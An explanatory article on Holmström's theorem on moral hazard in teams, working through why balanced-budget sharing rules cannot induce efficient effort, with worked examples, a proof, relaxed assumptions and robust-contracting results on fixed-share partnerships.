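# Holmström's theorem on moral hazard in teams: why a balanced budget blunts incentives, and what production technology and networks do to the result

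## What is the problem of paying a team whose efforts cannot be observed?

Moral hazard in teams is a problem in the economics of contracts that arises when several people produce something together, each chooses how hard to work, and only their joint result can be measured to set pay. Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care, or to work less, when somebody else bears part of the consequences. Team members face this temptation because a member who works an extra hour bears the whole burden of that hour but receives only part of what it earns. Bengt Holmström (1982) gave the problem its standard form in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, and in 2016 he and Oliver Hart won the Nobel memorial prize in economics for their work on contracts.

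Suppose the partners in a law firm pool their fees and, at the end of the year, divide what remains after rent and salaries. A partner who spends a weekend improving a brief is the only one who gives up the weekend, but if the brief wins the firm a client, every partner gets a share of the fee. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, counts law firms, medical group practices, consulting firms and worker cooperatives as "full" partnerships, in which the owners do the work and make all the decisions. Weaker forms of sharing are much more common. Legros cites a 1987 count of 22 million American employees, a fifth of the labour force at the time, in more than 400,000 profit-sharing plans.

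### Effort, surplus and sharing rules

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of teaching notes on Holmström's paper, models a team of n members, where n is at least two. Member i chooses an effort aᵢ of zero or more and bears a cost cᵢ(aᵢ), the smallest sum of money for which the member would willingly put in that much effort. More effort costs more, and each further unit costs at least as much as the one before.

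Together the efforts produce an output y, also in money. Any member's extra effort raises output, though never at an increasing rate. What a member cares about is pay minus effort cost. The model leaves out fear of risk, pleasure in the work and concern for colleagues. Surplus is what the team as a whole gains from working, output minus everybody's costs:

S = y − c₁(a₁) − … − cₙ(aₙ).

An outcome is efficient if no other feasible outcome would make every member better off. Because members value money one for one, Border can reduce this to two conditions, that the efforts maximise surplus and that the members receive the whole output. If the team's efforts gave less surplus than they could, the members could switch to better efforts, compensate each person for any change in effort cost, and split the gain equally, leaving everyone better off. "Efficient effort" therefore means the list of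 efforts that maximises S, regardless of who gets how much.

A sharing rule is a contract that states each member's pay, sᵢ(y), for every output the team might produce. The budget is balanced if

s₁(y) + … + sₙ(y) = y for every y.

The budget must balance for every y, so a firm that pays out all its profit in a normal year but sends some of it to charity after a bad one does not have a balanced budget in this sense. Border allows fines, which push a member's pay below zero, but under a balanced budget the money has to go to the other members.

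Under a sharing rule, each member's pay depends on everyone's effort, so the members are playing a game. A Nash equilibrium of that game is a list of efforts from which no member gains by changing only his or her own. If the efficient efforts form a Nash equilibrium, the members can agree on them and nobody has a selfish reason to break the agreement. If they do not, at least one member would gain by breaking the agreement, and keeping it depends on that person's conscience.

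### What colleagues see and what a court can enforce

Partners in a small practice often know who is coasting, but that knowledge is of little use in a contract. A court can enforce a clause only if it can establish the facts the clause refers to, which is why Legros ranks verifiability above observability. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to Holmström and Hart's prize, describes several ways a contract on effort can fail. The action may be hidden. If it is visible, the parties may be unable to describe it fully in advance. Even if they can see and describe it, a court may be unable to verify which action someone took.

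A three-partner firm might promise a full share to each partner who "prepares cases diligently". If one partner stops doing so and the other two notice, the accused partner can reply in court that the year's cases were hard and that the two witnesses would receive the forfeited share. The firm's accounts show the judge what it earned, but timesheets record only the hours partners claim, not the attention they gave. The other two may still act on what they know outside court, by showing disapproval or refusing to cooperate later, but the written contract has to be based on y.

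An employer can sometimes get ideal effort from a single worker without observing that effort. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), goes through the cases in which this is possible. One such case is when luck plays no part in output. Output then reveals effort exactly, so a contract on output is as good as a contract on effort. The employer can promise a fixed wage if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short.

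This no longer works when a second worker joins the same setting. A shortfall in joint output still proves that somebody worked too little, but it doesn't identify who. The team problem can therefore arise even when everyone knows exactly how effort turns into money, without the bad luck, noisy measurement or fear of risk that usually cause difficulty with a single worker.

### Two members with equal shares

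The smallest example has two members and the simplest possible technology:

y = a₁ + a₂, with an effort cost of a²/2 for each member.

Each unit of effort adds one unit of output, whoever supplies it. A member already giving effort a bears a marginal cost of a, so each increase in effort is more costly than the last. Surplus is output minus the two members' costs, or a₁ + a₂ − a₁²/2 − a₂²/2. Raising either member's effort increases the surplus as long as the marginal cost, a, is below the extra output, 1, so the efficient efforts are 1 and 1. Output is then 2, each member bears a cost of 1/2, and the surplus is 1.

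If the members split output equally, member 1 receives (a₁ + a₂)/2 and bears a cost of a₁²/2. An extra unit of effort adds one unit to output, but member 1 receives only half of it and so stops when the extra cost reaches 1/2. Member 2 does the same, so both choose an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1, each member bears a cost of 1/8, and the surplus is 3/4. A quarter of the possible surplus is lost, even though both members know how production works and neither makes a mistake.

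A promise to work harder would not help. The following table shows one member's payoff (pay minus cost) under equal shares when each member chooses between the efficient effort and the selfish one.

| Own effort | Colleague's effort is 1 | Colleague's effort is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Each member gains 1/8 by choosing the lower effort, whatever the colleague does. Yet both would be better off if both worked at 1, which would give each of them 1/2 instead of the 3/8 they end up with. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which two people's self-interested choices leave both worse off. Legros draws the same comparison for partnerships in general, and likens joint output to a semi-public good, since a partner is entitled to a given share of it whatever he or she has contributed.

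The example also shows that a balanced budget does no harm by itself. If a court could verify efforts, the contract could pay each member his or her own contribution, aᵢ. The payments would add up to y at every output. Each member would weigh a full unit of extra pay against the cost of an extra unit of effort, and both would choose an effort of 1. The loss appears only when the payments must always add up to total output and can depend only on that total.

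### Larger teams

With n members, output is the sum of n efforts and each member keeps 1/n of it. Everyone now stops when the cost of a little more effort reaches 1/n, so each effort is 1/n. Total output is n × 1/n = 1, whatever the size of the team: each new member brings in just enough work to offset what the others withdraw. Total cost is n × (1/n)²/2 = 1/(2n), which leaves a surplus of 1 − 1/(2n). Efficient efforts would still be 1 for each member, with a surplus of n/2. Dividing the first by the second gives the fraction of the best surplus that the team reaches:

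(2n − 1)/n².

| Members | Effort of each | Surplus reached | Best surplus | Fraction reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 56% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 36% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.95 | 5 | 19% |
| 100 | 1/100 | 0.995 | 50 | 2% |

The additive example isolates the damage from sharing by leaving out any gain from working together. Its best surplus per head is 1/2 at every team size, which is also what a person working alone and keeping everything would earn, so the members have no reason to form a team. Real partnerships presumably exist because people produce more together than apart, so the 19% is not a forecast for a law firm with ten partners.

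The evidence Legros collects fits poorly with the most pessimistic results in the table. He cites 1985 findings by Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin that large law firms were becoming the norm and were more profitable than small ones, though less stable, and that partners generally shared the whole residual profit. Legros also quotes the economist Sherwin Rosen's "survivor principle", the inference that forms of organisation which persist must keep their efficiency losses tolerable. That inference is loose, since a partnership can survive a large loss if the gains from working together are larger still, but it is a fair reason not to treat the example as a description of actual firms.

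### Where the problem came from

Economists studied teams for years before they worried about members' motives. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, chose the team as a first step towards a theory of organisations because it was a particularly simple case. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the idea in their 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018), in the *New Palgrave* dictionary of economics, defines a team as a group whose members have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Nobody shirks in such a team because everybody wants the same thing, so the problem is to coordinate the members by settling who should know what and who should decide what.

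In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) dropped the assumption of a common interest. He asked how the head of an organisation could pay employees so that they would behave as if they formed a team, and he compared two familiar schemes. Under the first, the head pays a wage only to employees who do their jobs properly, which requires knowing what each employee did and should have done. Under the second, every employee gets a fixed salary plus a share of the organisation's payoff. The head then needs to know only the payoff, but one employee's poor decision reduces everybody's pay.

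In Groves's model, profit sharing nevertheless works with any positive share, however small, because employees care only about their compensation and a good decision is no harder for them than a bad one. Groves acknowledged in a footnote that a larger share might be expected to motivate people more strongly, but set the matter aside as outside his method. He also saw no reason why the payments should add up to any particular fraction of the total. Holmström's problem arises when people dislike effort, which makes the size of the share matter, and the shares must add up to one.

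Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms exist to monitor the effort of individuals who work in teams, as VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* recounts. One person specialises in monitoring, pays each worker a wage sufficient for the right effort, and keeps the residual, the money left after wages. In the two-member example, a monitor who could see both efforts would pay each worker 1/2 for an effort of 1 and nothing for less. Output would be 2 and the monitor would keep 1. The residual gives the monitor a reason to watch closely, since each unit of effort lost to unnoticed shirking reduces the monitor's income by one unit. But it also gives the monitor a reason to accuse honest workers of shirking, and they have little defence if no court can verify effort.

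Holmström's paper first circulated in 1981 as a Northwestern University discussion paper and appeared in the *Bell Journal of Economics* in 1982. He kept the idea of a residual claimant but dropped the requirement that this person monitor the team. In his account, what matters is that someone other than the members can keep money they forfeit. He concludes in the 1982 abstract that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate will have an advantage over partnerships that distribute output among their workers.

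The paper also covers competition among workers, or relative performance evaluation. Two salespeople in neighbouring towns may both have a poor year because of the same recession. Holmström explains in the lecture that one agent's results help in judging another's when they carry information about outside conditions that affect both, because the employer can then filter out some of the luck. In the 1982 paper, he finds no other merit in such comparisons: "Competition per se is worthless." Comparing workers requires a separate measure of what each achieved, which partners with a single joint figure lack. Where luck plays no part, there is also nothing to filter out. Relative evaluation therefore does not reduce the partners' free-rider problem.

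Holmström's result also covers sharing rules other than the equal split. The partners could divide the output in unequal fractions, pay bonuses for reaching a target, or impose fines that pass from one member to another. Under standard conditions, none of these rules makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium if the budget balances.

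## Why can no balanced sharing rule produce efficient effort?

Holmström's result depends on several assumptions. Border, whose notes fill gaps in the proof in Holmström's appendix, uses these:

- At least two members choose their efforts independently.
- Output depends on the efforts alone, with no luck involved. It rises smoothly with each member's effort, never at an increasing rate.
- Each member's payoff is pay minus effort cost, so a dollar is worth a dollar to everyone, rich or poor. Costs also rise smoothly, never at a decreasing rate.
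- Some list of efforts maximises surplus. Every effort on that list is above zero, and the surplus is positive.
- Pay depends on output alone and may be negative, and the budget balances.

"Smoothly" here means without jumps or kinks, so the curve has a definite slope everywhere. The theorem is that, under these assumptions, no sharing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium.

### Two misreadings

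A balanced sharing rule usually has a Nash equilibrium. The equal split in the two-member example had one, but it was inefficient. Popular summaries often present the theorem as a trilemma in which a team can have any two of a balanced budget, a Nash equilibrium and efficiency, but not all three. Read literally, this wrongly suggests that a team that pays out everything it earns might never settle on any pattern of effort.

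*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) errs in the other direction by saying that Holmström assumed equal sharing of output and proved that everyone exerts minimal effort in the only equilibrium. Holmström assumed no particular division, and in the two-member example, members who share equally still give half the efficient effort. Minimal effort is the right prediction in a special case where each unit of effort costs the same however much a member has already given. For example, if every unit cost 0.7 and brought its supplier 0.5, nobody would supply any. The paper is right, though, that talking does not solve the problem within the model.

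In an inefficient equilibrium, some members may work too much while others work too little. Suppose member 1's pay rises by 2 for each extra unit of output while member 2's falls by 1, so that total pay still rises by 1. Member 1 works until the marginal cost of effort reaches 2, and member 2 does nothing. Output is 2, the efficient level, but member 1's effort costs 2²/2 = 2, so the surplus is zero.

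### The calculus argument

A short argument disposes of every sharing rule that has a definite slope at the efficient output. At the efficient efforts, a little more work from member i must add as much to output as it adds to cost. If it added more, the team could raise its surplus by having member i work harder, and if it added less, by having member i ease off. In symbols,

∂y/∂aᵢ = cᵢ′(aᵢ).

The left side is the member's marginal product, the extra output from a little more effort when the others' efforts stay fixed. The right side is the marginal cost of that effort.

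A member who considers only his or her own payoff makes a different comparison. Extra effort raises output, and output raises the member's pay at the rate sᵢ′(y), the slope of the sharing rule. The member is content to stay at the efficient effort only if

sᵢ′(y) × ∂y/∂aᵢ = cᵢ′(aᵢ).

Both conditions can hold only if sᵢ′(y) = 1, meaning the member's pay rises one for one with output. Legros states the same requirement as a partner's marginal revenue being equal to his marginal contribution. The requirement applies to every member, so the n slopes would have to sum to n.

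Under a balanced budget, total pay equals output, so the members' shares of an extra dollar of output sum to 1. For efficient effort, each member would have to receive the whole extra dollar, so a team of ten would have to pay out ten extra dollars for each one it earned.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, explains the conflict in terms of the residual claimant, who receives all of any increase in output and so has the right incentive. Under a balanced budget, not everybody can be the residual claimant. In the example, member 1 could promise member 2 a fixed payment of 0.3 and keep the rest. Member 1 would then choose the efficient effort of 1, but member 2, whose payment doesn't depend on output, would choose zero. The surplus would be 1/2, less than under the equal split.

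### Why jumps and kinks need a separate proof

Border calls this argument a "fake proof" because it assumes that the sharing rule has a slope at the efficient output. Many ordinary contracts do not. A bonus for reaching a sales target makes pay jump at the target, so there are no slopes to add up there, and a commission rate that changes at a quota puts a kink in pay at the quota. Rasmusen therefore states his textbook version only for differentiable contracts, which have a slope everywhere, and says the intuition also applies to other contracts.

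A jump in the sharing rule can make a tiny shortfall in output trigger a large loss of pay for one member, but if the budget balances, another member gains from the shortfall. Suppose the two members split output equally if it reaches 2, but member 2 must pay member 1 a fine of 1/4 if it falls short. The budget still balances at every output. If member 1 chooses an effort of 1, member 2 will do the same, because the best alternative, an effort of 1/2, gives a payoff of 3/8, while an effort of 1 gives 1/2. But member 1 can collect the fine by working less and causing a shortfall. If member 2 chooses an effort of 1, dropping to an effort of 1/2 raises member 1's payoff from 1/2 to 7/8.

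Border's full proof shows that no other arrangement of jumps works either. It relies only on comparisons between two levels of pay, which can be made whether or not the rule has a slope.

### The full proof

Suppose, for contradiction, that some balanced sharing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium. Call those efforts a₁\*, …, aₙ\* and the output they produce y\*.

For any small amount of output ε, each member j has a lower effort aⱼ(ε) that would reduce output to exactly y\* − ε if everyone else stayed at the efficient effort. This is because every member starts from a positive effort and output falls without jumps as the member cuts back. ε must be smaller than the output the team would lose if any one member stopped working. The cuts may differ in size, but the resulting output is the same whoever makes the cut. For example, a surgeon might need to work five minutes less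 and an assistant twenty minutes less to reduce a clinic's output by the same amount.

**Deterrence.** In an equilibrium, no member gains by making such a cut. The pay that member j would lose must therefore be at least as large as the effort cost that member j would save:

sⱼ(y\*) − sⱼ(y\* − ε) ≥ cⱼ(aⱼ\*) − cⱼ(aⱼ(ε)).

**Adding up.** There is one such condition for each member. On the left, the sum is total pay at y\* minus total pay at y\* − ε. The budget balances at both outputs, so the difference is exactly ε, regardless of any jumps in the individual rules. The sum of the conditions is therefore

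ε ≥ the n members' cost savings, added together.

Now let i be the member whose saving is smallest. The total is at least n times that saving:

ε ≥ n × [cᵢ(aᵢ\*) − cᵢ(aᵢ(ε))].

**Shrinking ε.** Write d for the size of member i's cut in effort. When d is small, the output lost, ε, is very nearly the marginal product times d, and the cost saved is very nearly the marginal cost times d. At the efficient efforts, marginal cost equals marginal product. Dividing both sides by d and letting ε go to zero removes the approximation errors and leaves

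∂y/∂aᵢ ≥ n × ∂y/∂aᵢ.

The marginal product cannot be at least n times itself, because it is positive and n is two or more. The model assumes that working harder always raises output, and that output never rises at an increasing rate. If the marginal product were zero at some effort, working harder than that could not raise output, which would contradict the first assumption. Therefore, no balanced rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium.

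The member with the smallest saving may change as ε shrinks. Border handles this by noting that there are only n members, so in an infinite sequence of ever smaller ε, at least one member must have the smallest saving infinitely often. The last step applies to that member.

In the two-member example, a member who cuts effort from 1 to 1 − ε reduces the team's output by ε and saves ε − ε²/2 in effort cost.

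| Output lost | Effort cost saved by the member who cut back | Total pay cut needed to deter both members | Total pay cut under a balanced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.0199 | 0.01 |

A balanced budget is just enough to deter both members from stopping work altogether. It can't deter both from working slightly less, because their combined pay falls only by the output lost. As the reduction in effort gets smaller, the combined pay cut needed to deter them approaches twice that loss.

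### Nobody knows who shirked

The contradiction arises because pay after a shortfall cannot depend on who caused it. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, explains that a rule based only on output must punish all the partners together, because output does not show which of them defected.

If one of ten law partners, all working at the efficient level, slackens just enough to lose the firm $1,000, that partner saves effort worth nearly $1,000, because at the efficient level the last bit of work earns the firm about as much as avoiding it is worth to the partner. Deterring this takes a pay cut of nearly $1,000. The other nine have the same temptation, and the accounts would look the same whichever partner slackened. All ten must therefore face the same cut, which comes to nearly $10,000 in total. But the firm has lost only $1,000, and under a balanced budget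 the partners' combined pay can fall by only that much. The remaining sum, nearly $9,000, would have to go to somebody, and a partner who stood to receive it would have a reason to bring about the shortfall.

### What each assumption does

#### A budget that balances at every output

The proof uses budget balance at both y\* and y\* − ε, because a rule that balances only at y\* can produce efficient effort. Suppose each member of the two-member team receives y − 1. Pay rises one for one with output, so both choose an effort of 1, output is 2, and the two payments of 1 add up to it. But if output were 1.9, the members would receive only 1.8 in total, and if it were 2.1, they would be owed 2.2. An outsider would have to keep the extra 0.1 in the first case and pay the missing 0.1 in the second.

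d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, prove a general result of this kind for teams whose output is partly random. If the budget has to balance only on average, some scheme of payments makes the efficient actions an equilibrium and leaves every member willing to take part, as long as those actions produce no loss overall. They point out that an outside party must then make up the difference in particular cases.

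*Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) shows that combining shares of output with fixed transfers between workers and a firm can achieve efficiency when output carries no risk. The transfers help because they are made with the firm. A fixed payment from one member to another would not change how much each member's pay rises with each extra unit of output, and those increases would still sum to 1.

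#### A positive efficient effort for every member

This condition matters because, without it, a member whose efficient effort is zero can play the role of an outsider. If the example includes a third member whose effort costs 2 per unit and adds only 1 to output, that member's efficient effort is zero. Members 1 and 2 each receive y − 1, and member 3 receives the remainder, 2 − y. The payments add up to y at every output. Members 1 and 2 choose an effort of 1 and member 3 chooses zero, so the efficient efforts are an equilibrium under a balanced budget.

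The proof does not apply here because member 3 has no effort to cut. The sharing rule can therefore pay this member more when output falls without encouraging shirking, which it could not do for a working member.

#### Pay that depends on output alone

Miller relaxes this assumption by letting one partner see the effort of at least one colleague and file a report that affects everyone's pay. For teams of three or more, he constructs a rule that balances the budget, limits how much anyone can lose, and makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium. With only two partners, the impossibility remains even if one sees everything the other does. Whatever the contract takes from the accused partner goes to the accuser, who could shirk and then report that the colleague had shirked.

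Several measures of output can also help to separate one member's shirking from another's. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, gives a condition that covers all but exceptional cases. The number of separate output measures must be greater than the team's total number of effort choices divided by n − 1, where n is the number of members. If each member makes a single choice, a pair needs three measures and any larger team needs two. One measure is never enough, because n/(n − 1) is always greater than 1.

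#### Output without luck

Randomness in output can sometimes make incentives easier to design in a team, though it usually makes them harder. If one member's shirking tends to produce a different pattern of results from another's, the pattern is evidence of who shirked, and the contract can use it. Legros and Matsushima (1991) worked out the exact condition under which a partnership with random output can be efficient.

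Luck that only adds a random sum to output does not help in this way. The matching cuts in the proof would then all have the same effect on the odds of each result, so the same argument applies to average pay. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet also recall a 1986 example by Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin in which two partners can see only whether output is high or low, and either result is possible whatever they do. Even if the partners work together repeatedly, every equilibrium falls short of efficiency by at least some fixed amount.

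#### Members who value money linearly

The proof adds up pay cuts and compares them with effort costs, all in dollars. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, instead assumes that members dislike risk. In one of his contracts, any shortfall triggers a lottery in which one randomly chosen member pays a heavy fine and the others divide the money. All the money stays in the team, but each member would rather lose the lottery's average cost for certain than face the lottery. If members are risk-averse enough, or have enough to lose, the efficient efforts become an equilibrium.

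Risk aversion makes efficient effort possible only with the lottery. If the contract instead fixed each member's pay at every output, a small shortfall could cost the members only small sums, and people weigh small, certain losses almost in proportion to their size. The proof would then hold with little change. Rasmusen wrote that Holmström had made no error, but that readers might be misled because they were used to models in which risk aversion prevents efficiency and would not expect it to make efficiency possible.

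#### Smooth production and finely adjustable effort

The impossibility holds even without Border's condition that output never rises at an increasing rate. Miller quotes a result by Patrick Legros and Steven Matthews that assumes only positive marginal products, smooth output and costs, and efficient efforts that members can adjust in either direction. Border's proof uses the extra condition only to guarantee that the marginal product is positive.

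The result depends on smoothness and finely adjustable effort. If the two members of the example could choose only between efforts of 0 and 1, the equal split would work, because each would get a payoff of 1/2 either way and so have no reason to leave the efficient effort. When efforts come in a few fixed sizes, two members' cuts rarely lower output by exactly the same amount, so the size of the shortfall is usually enough to tell who caused it. When effort is finely adjustable, each member can always find a cut that lowers output by the same amount as a colleague's.

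Legros and Matthews (1993) show that partnerships with a finite number of possible actions can typically be efficient. Some partnerships with Leontief technologies, in which inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, can also be efficient. When one member of such a partnership cuts back, part of the others' work is wasted too, so output can fall by much more than the effort saved.

The theorem also allows nearly efficient outcomes. Legros and Matthews find that many teams with smooth production can come close to the efficient surplus if one partner occasionally and at random takes an inefficient action. How close they can come depends on how much money the partners can be made to forfeit.

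## How well can a team do if it pays out everything it produces?

Holmström's theorem rules out efficient effort under a balanced budget, but it does not determine how large the unavoidable loss is. The size of the loss follows from an equation that holds under every balanced sharing rule.

### The adding-up condition

For each member, divide the marginal cost of effort by the marginal product:

rᵢ = cᵢ′(aᵢ) ÷ ∂y/∂aᵢ.

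This ratio is the dollar cost to member i of the effort needed to add one more dollar to output. If a partner could bring in another $100 with work that she would do for $40, her ratio is 0.4. At the efficient effort levels, every member's ratio is 1.

Now take any balanced rule and any Nash equilibrium in which every member works and nobody chooses an effort at random. A cut that lowers output by a small amount ε saves member i about rᵢε in effort. By the argument in Border's proof, all the members' savings together can be at most ε, so the ratios sum to at most 1. Iwata, in *Team production and constant share*, adds the comparison of small increases. Each member could work harder and raise output by ε, at a cost of about rᵢε. Nobody gains from doing so, so each member's pay rises by no more than the cost. Combined pay rises by ε, and the ratios therefore sum to at least 1. Together,

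r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = 1.

Efficient effort would require the ratios to sum to n. In a firm with ten partners, the average ratio is 0.1, so the typical partner stops working when producing another $100 for the firm would take only $10 worth of effort.

Like the theorem, the condition can fail if somebody does no work. In teams of three or more, this exception is large. Suppose that in the ten-member additive team, nine members' pay rises one for one with output, and the tenth member's pay falls by 8 for each extra unit. The budget balances at every output. The nine choose an effort of 1, the tenth does nothing, and the surplus is 4.5, or 90% of the best possible, compared with 19% under the equal split. The tenth member, who could have been productive, instead acts as an outsider who profits when the others work less. A pair can't gain this way, since one person working alone produces a surplus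 of at most 1/2.

### Why fixed percentages are enough

Iwata proves that, as long as everyone works, a team cannot do better with bonuses, quotas or a sliding scale than with plain percentages. Whatever efforts an elaborate balanced rule produces, the team can get the same efforts by giving each member i a fixed share of output equal to his or her ratio rᵢ at those efforts. The shares sum to 1, so the budget balances. A little more effort then brings member i extra pay of rᵢ times the marginal product, which equals the marginal cost of that effort. Because output never rises at an increasing rate and cost never at a decreasing one, no change of effort, large or small, would make the member better off.

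For example, suppose the two-member team splits the first 0.5 of output equally and gives member 1 80% of everything above that. The members choose efforts of 0.8 and 0.2, as they would under a plain 80/20 split. The change in shares at 0.5 doesn't help because, under a balanced budget, one member's rate of pay can fall only if the other's rises. The lower rate could persuade one member to stop there, but the higher rate gives the other a reason to work more.

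The two-part rule pays the members 0.65 and 0.35, while the plain split pays them 0.8 and 0.2. Adding a fixed payment of 0.15 from member 1 to member 2 to the plain split removes the difference without affecting effort. *Sharing rules in teams* (Nandeibam, 2002) lets the team choose its rule by any procedure, such as bargaining, and shows that the procedure need consider only linear rules. Under limited liability, which sets a minimum on each member's pay, the procedure must also consider rules made of several straight segments. The example suggests why, since the fixed payment would leave member 1 owing money if output fell below about 0.19, while the two-part rule never leaves anyone in debt.

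Iwata's proof assumes that output doesn't depend on luck, that production and costs are smooth, and that members value money linearly. It therefore doesn't apply to Rasmusen's lottery for risk-averse members or to the nearly efficient schemes of Legros and Matthews, in which one partner's effort is partly random.

### The best percentages

In the additive example, each member's effort equals his or her share, so output is 1 however the team divides it. The division affects only the total cost of effort, which is lowest when the shares are equal. The equal split's 75% is therefore the most any balanced rule can achieve for a pair. For larger teams, the fractions given earlier for the equal split are the most a balanced rule can achieve while everyone works.

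Now let the members differ in productivity:

y = k₁a₁ + k₂a₂, with k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1,

and keep the effort cost at a²/2. The efficient efforts are 2 and 1, which give an output of 5 and a surplus of 2.5. If member i has a share αᵢ, he or she chooses an effort of αᵢkᵢ, and the team falls short of the best surplus by

k₁²(1 − α₁)²/2 + k₂²(1 − α₂)²/2.

The shares must sum to 1, and the shortfall is smallest when α₁ = k₁²/(k₁² + k₂²), which here is 4/5.

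| Shares of members 1 and 2 | Efforts | Output | Surplus | Fraction of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.875 | 75% |
| 80% and 20% | 1.6 and 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 84% |
| 100% and 0% | 2 and 0 | 4 | 2 | 80% |

Productivity is squared because a member who is twice as productive puts in twice the effort for a given share, and each unit of effort produces twice as much. Even so, member 1 should not get everything. As member 1's share approaches 100%, the last few percentage points motivate work that is barely worth the effort, while the same points would motivate member 2 to start on work that is almost no burden.

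In larger teams, the least productive members may get no share. With productivities of 2, 2 and 1, the best shares are 50%, 50% and 0%.

A member's income can include a fixed payment as well as a share of output. If the pair moved from the equal split to 80/20, member 1's payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1.44 and member 2's would drop from 1.125 to 0.66, so member 2 would presumably refuse. But if member 1 also paid member 2 a fixed 0.55, member 1 would get 0.89 and member 2 would get 1.21, both more than under the equal split.

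These formulas assume that production is smooth and that neither member's effort changes the other's productivity, so they don't apply to a task that fails at its weakest link or to a network.

### When the designer does not know what the members can do

So far, the contract's designer has known exactly what each member can do and how it affects output. Dai and Toikka's *Robust Incentives for Teams* (2022) drops that assumption. The designer now knows some of the actions open to each member, with their costs and likely results, but suspects there are others. The members know all of them. Output may depend partly on luck, and nobody's pay can be negative.

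The designer judges a contract by its guarantee. Each possible set of actions that includes the known ones defines a game, and the guarantee is the lowest expected surplus across these games when the team plays the best equilibrium in each. The designer attaches no probabilities to the possible sets. Dai and Toikka show that, among balanced contracts, one that pays each member a fixed share gives the highest guarantee.

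The argument begins with contracts that set team members against each other. Dai and Toikka use a contest in which an employer pays a prize to whichever of two workers produces more, and splits it if they tie. Suppose each worker can steal credit for the other's output without effort, but they produce nothing if both steal. If neither steals, at least one expects no more than half the prize and could get all of it by stealing. If one steals, the other does best to steal too. In the only equilibrium, both steal, produce nothing and split the prize.

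A similar problem arises with any contract under which two members rank possible results differently. The designer can imagine a series of hidden actions, each benefiting one member at another's expense, that leads the team to the worst outcome. To rule this out, the members' pay must rise and fall together along a straight line. Under a balanced budget with no negative pay, everyone receives zero when output is worth zero, so each member must receive a fixed percentage of the output's value.

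Fixed percentages offer some protection because a member who secures a good payoff must also produce something for the others. *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (2023) illustrates this with a worker who receives a quarter of output. If the worker can secure an expected payoff of 1,000, the holder of the other three quarters can expect at least 3,000, whatever the worker chooses to do.

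They still leave room for free-riding. In the additive pair with equal shares, output is 1 and each member bears an effort cost of 1/8. Suppose member 1 finds a shortcut that costs no effort but lowers output by 1/4. Member 1 loses 1/8 in pay and saves 1/8 in effort, so is just willing to take it. If member 2 finds a similar shortcut, output falls to 1/2. Effort now costs nothing, so the surplus is also 1/2, compared with 3/4 if the designer could be sure that no shortcuts existed. In general, Dai and Toikka find that a contract with shares αᵢ guarantees

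expected output − (c₁/α₁ + … + cₙ/αₙ),

evaluated at whichever known actions make it largest, provided that the result is not negative. For a given set of known actions, the best shares are in proportion to the square roots of the members' costs.

These shares generally differ from the best ones for a known technology. With productivities of 2 and 1, giving member 1 everything guarantees 2, while the 80/20 split guarantees only 1.7. The guarantee of 2 assumes that member 2, who then receives no share of the output, does no harm.

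Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, reaches a more negative conclusion about complicated contracts by assuming that the members themselves know the average output their efforts produce but not the odds of each level of output. Zuo asks which efforts would remain an equilibrium whatever those odds were. If output is zero whenever any one member does nothing, and even one member's pay is something other than a fixed amount plus a fixed share of output, the only such equilibrium is for everyone to do nothing. For any other efforts, there are odds under which a member could work slightly less without changing their average pay. This test is very demanding, so the result does not predict that a team with a sales bonus will stop work.

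Fixed percentages may not be best for an employer who keeps what is left after paying the team. Dai and Toikka find that, among contracts without a random element, a linear one also gives such an employer the highest guaranteed profit. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, show that the employer can often raise that guarantee by drawing the percentages at random. Their paper does not establish whether a balanced team could gain in the same way.

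### Team size

Hidden actions make large teams harder to justify. If a project needs $1,000 worth of effort from each member, one person working alone should take it on if it earns more than $1,000. With ten members, the total effort cost is $10,000, but each member gets a tenth of the output, so Dai and Toikka's formula divides each cost by 1/10. If these are the only productive actions the designer knows, the project must earn more than $100,000 before any balanced contract can guarantee a positive surplus. This threshold rises with the square of the number of members. In the additive example, the guarantee is 1/2 at every team size, the same as one person could earn alone.

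How quickly size does damage depends on the technology. Zuo considers teams in which a 1% increase in everyone's effort costs raises output by k%, with k below 1. With the best fixed shares, output is at least

(k/n)^(k/(1−k))

of the largest output that would still cover the cost of effort. The additive example has k = 1/2 and only just meets this bound, at 5% for ten members. If k were 0.2, ten members would be sure of at least 38%. Large teams therefore lose less when extra effort soon stops adding much to output.

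### Does the theory explain profit sharing?

Dai and Toikka present their result as a possible foundation for profit sharing in partnerships. It fits the simplicity of many partnership agreements, and it can explain why firms tie pay to the team's results even when they can measure individuals. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, supports this explanation by showing that even when the members' work does not interact, a contract that is best in the worst case must generally link one member's pay to another's performance.

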